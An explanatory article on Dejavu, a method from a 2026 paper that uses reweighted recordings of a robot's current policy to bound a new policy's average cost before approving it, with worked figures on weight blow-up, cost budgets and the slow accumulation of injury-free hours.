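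Once a robot is in use, its recorded behaviour can help decide whether a new policy is safe enough to replace the old one. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that tests a new policy without letting it control the robot. Dejavu reweights recordings of the current, safe policy, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. It then calculates an upper bound on the new policy's average cost and approves the policy only if this bound is within the budget.

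If the current policy waits for a person 50% of the time and the new one would wait 60% of the time, each recorded decision to wait gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The weights multiply over a run, so ten such decisions give a weight of about 6 and 50 give about 9,100. Long runs and large changes of behaviour are therefore hard to test, because a few recordings can dominate the result. Dejavu caps the weights, but it may underestimate the cost when the cap takes effect.

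The quality of the simulator affects only how much real data the test needs, not Dejavu's guarantee. Dejavu limits the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy, however many updates there are. In the simplest version, the first test uses half of the allowed probability, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds the limit. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.

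The cost budget is the main weakness of this approach for a robot near people. Dejavu limits the average cost, so a policy that occasionally injures someone can pass if the budget allows it. Showing that a policy meets a very small budget takes a lot of data. For example, if the weights allow a single run to count as up to ten collisions, showing that the average is below 0.01 collisions per run takes at least 3,000 runs at 95% confidence, even if the recordings contain no collisions. The guarantee also assumes that the workplace stays the same, which may not hold if people become more careless as they get used to the robot.

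Robots also accumulate working hours slowly. Fifty robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year provide 200,000 hours. After a year without injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as 15 per million hours, and lowering that upper limit to one per million would take 15 injury-free years. If a software update changes how the robots move, the earlier hours may no longer count in full. Near misses and shield interventions can give a warning much sooner, so they are worth recording from the first day.
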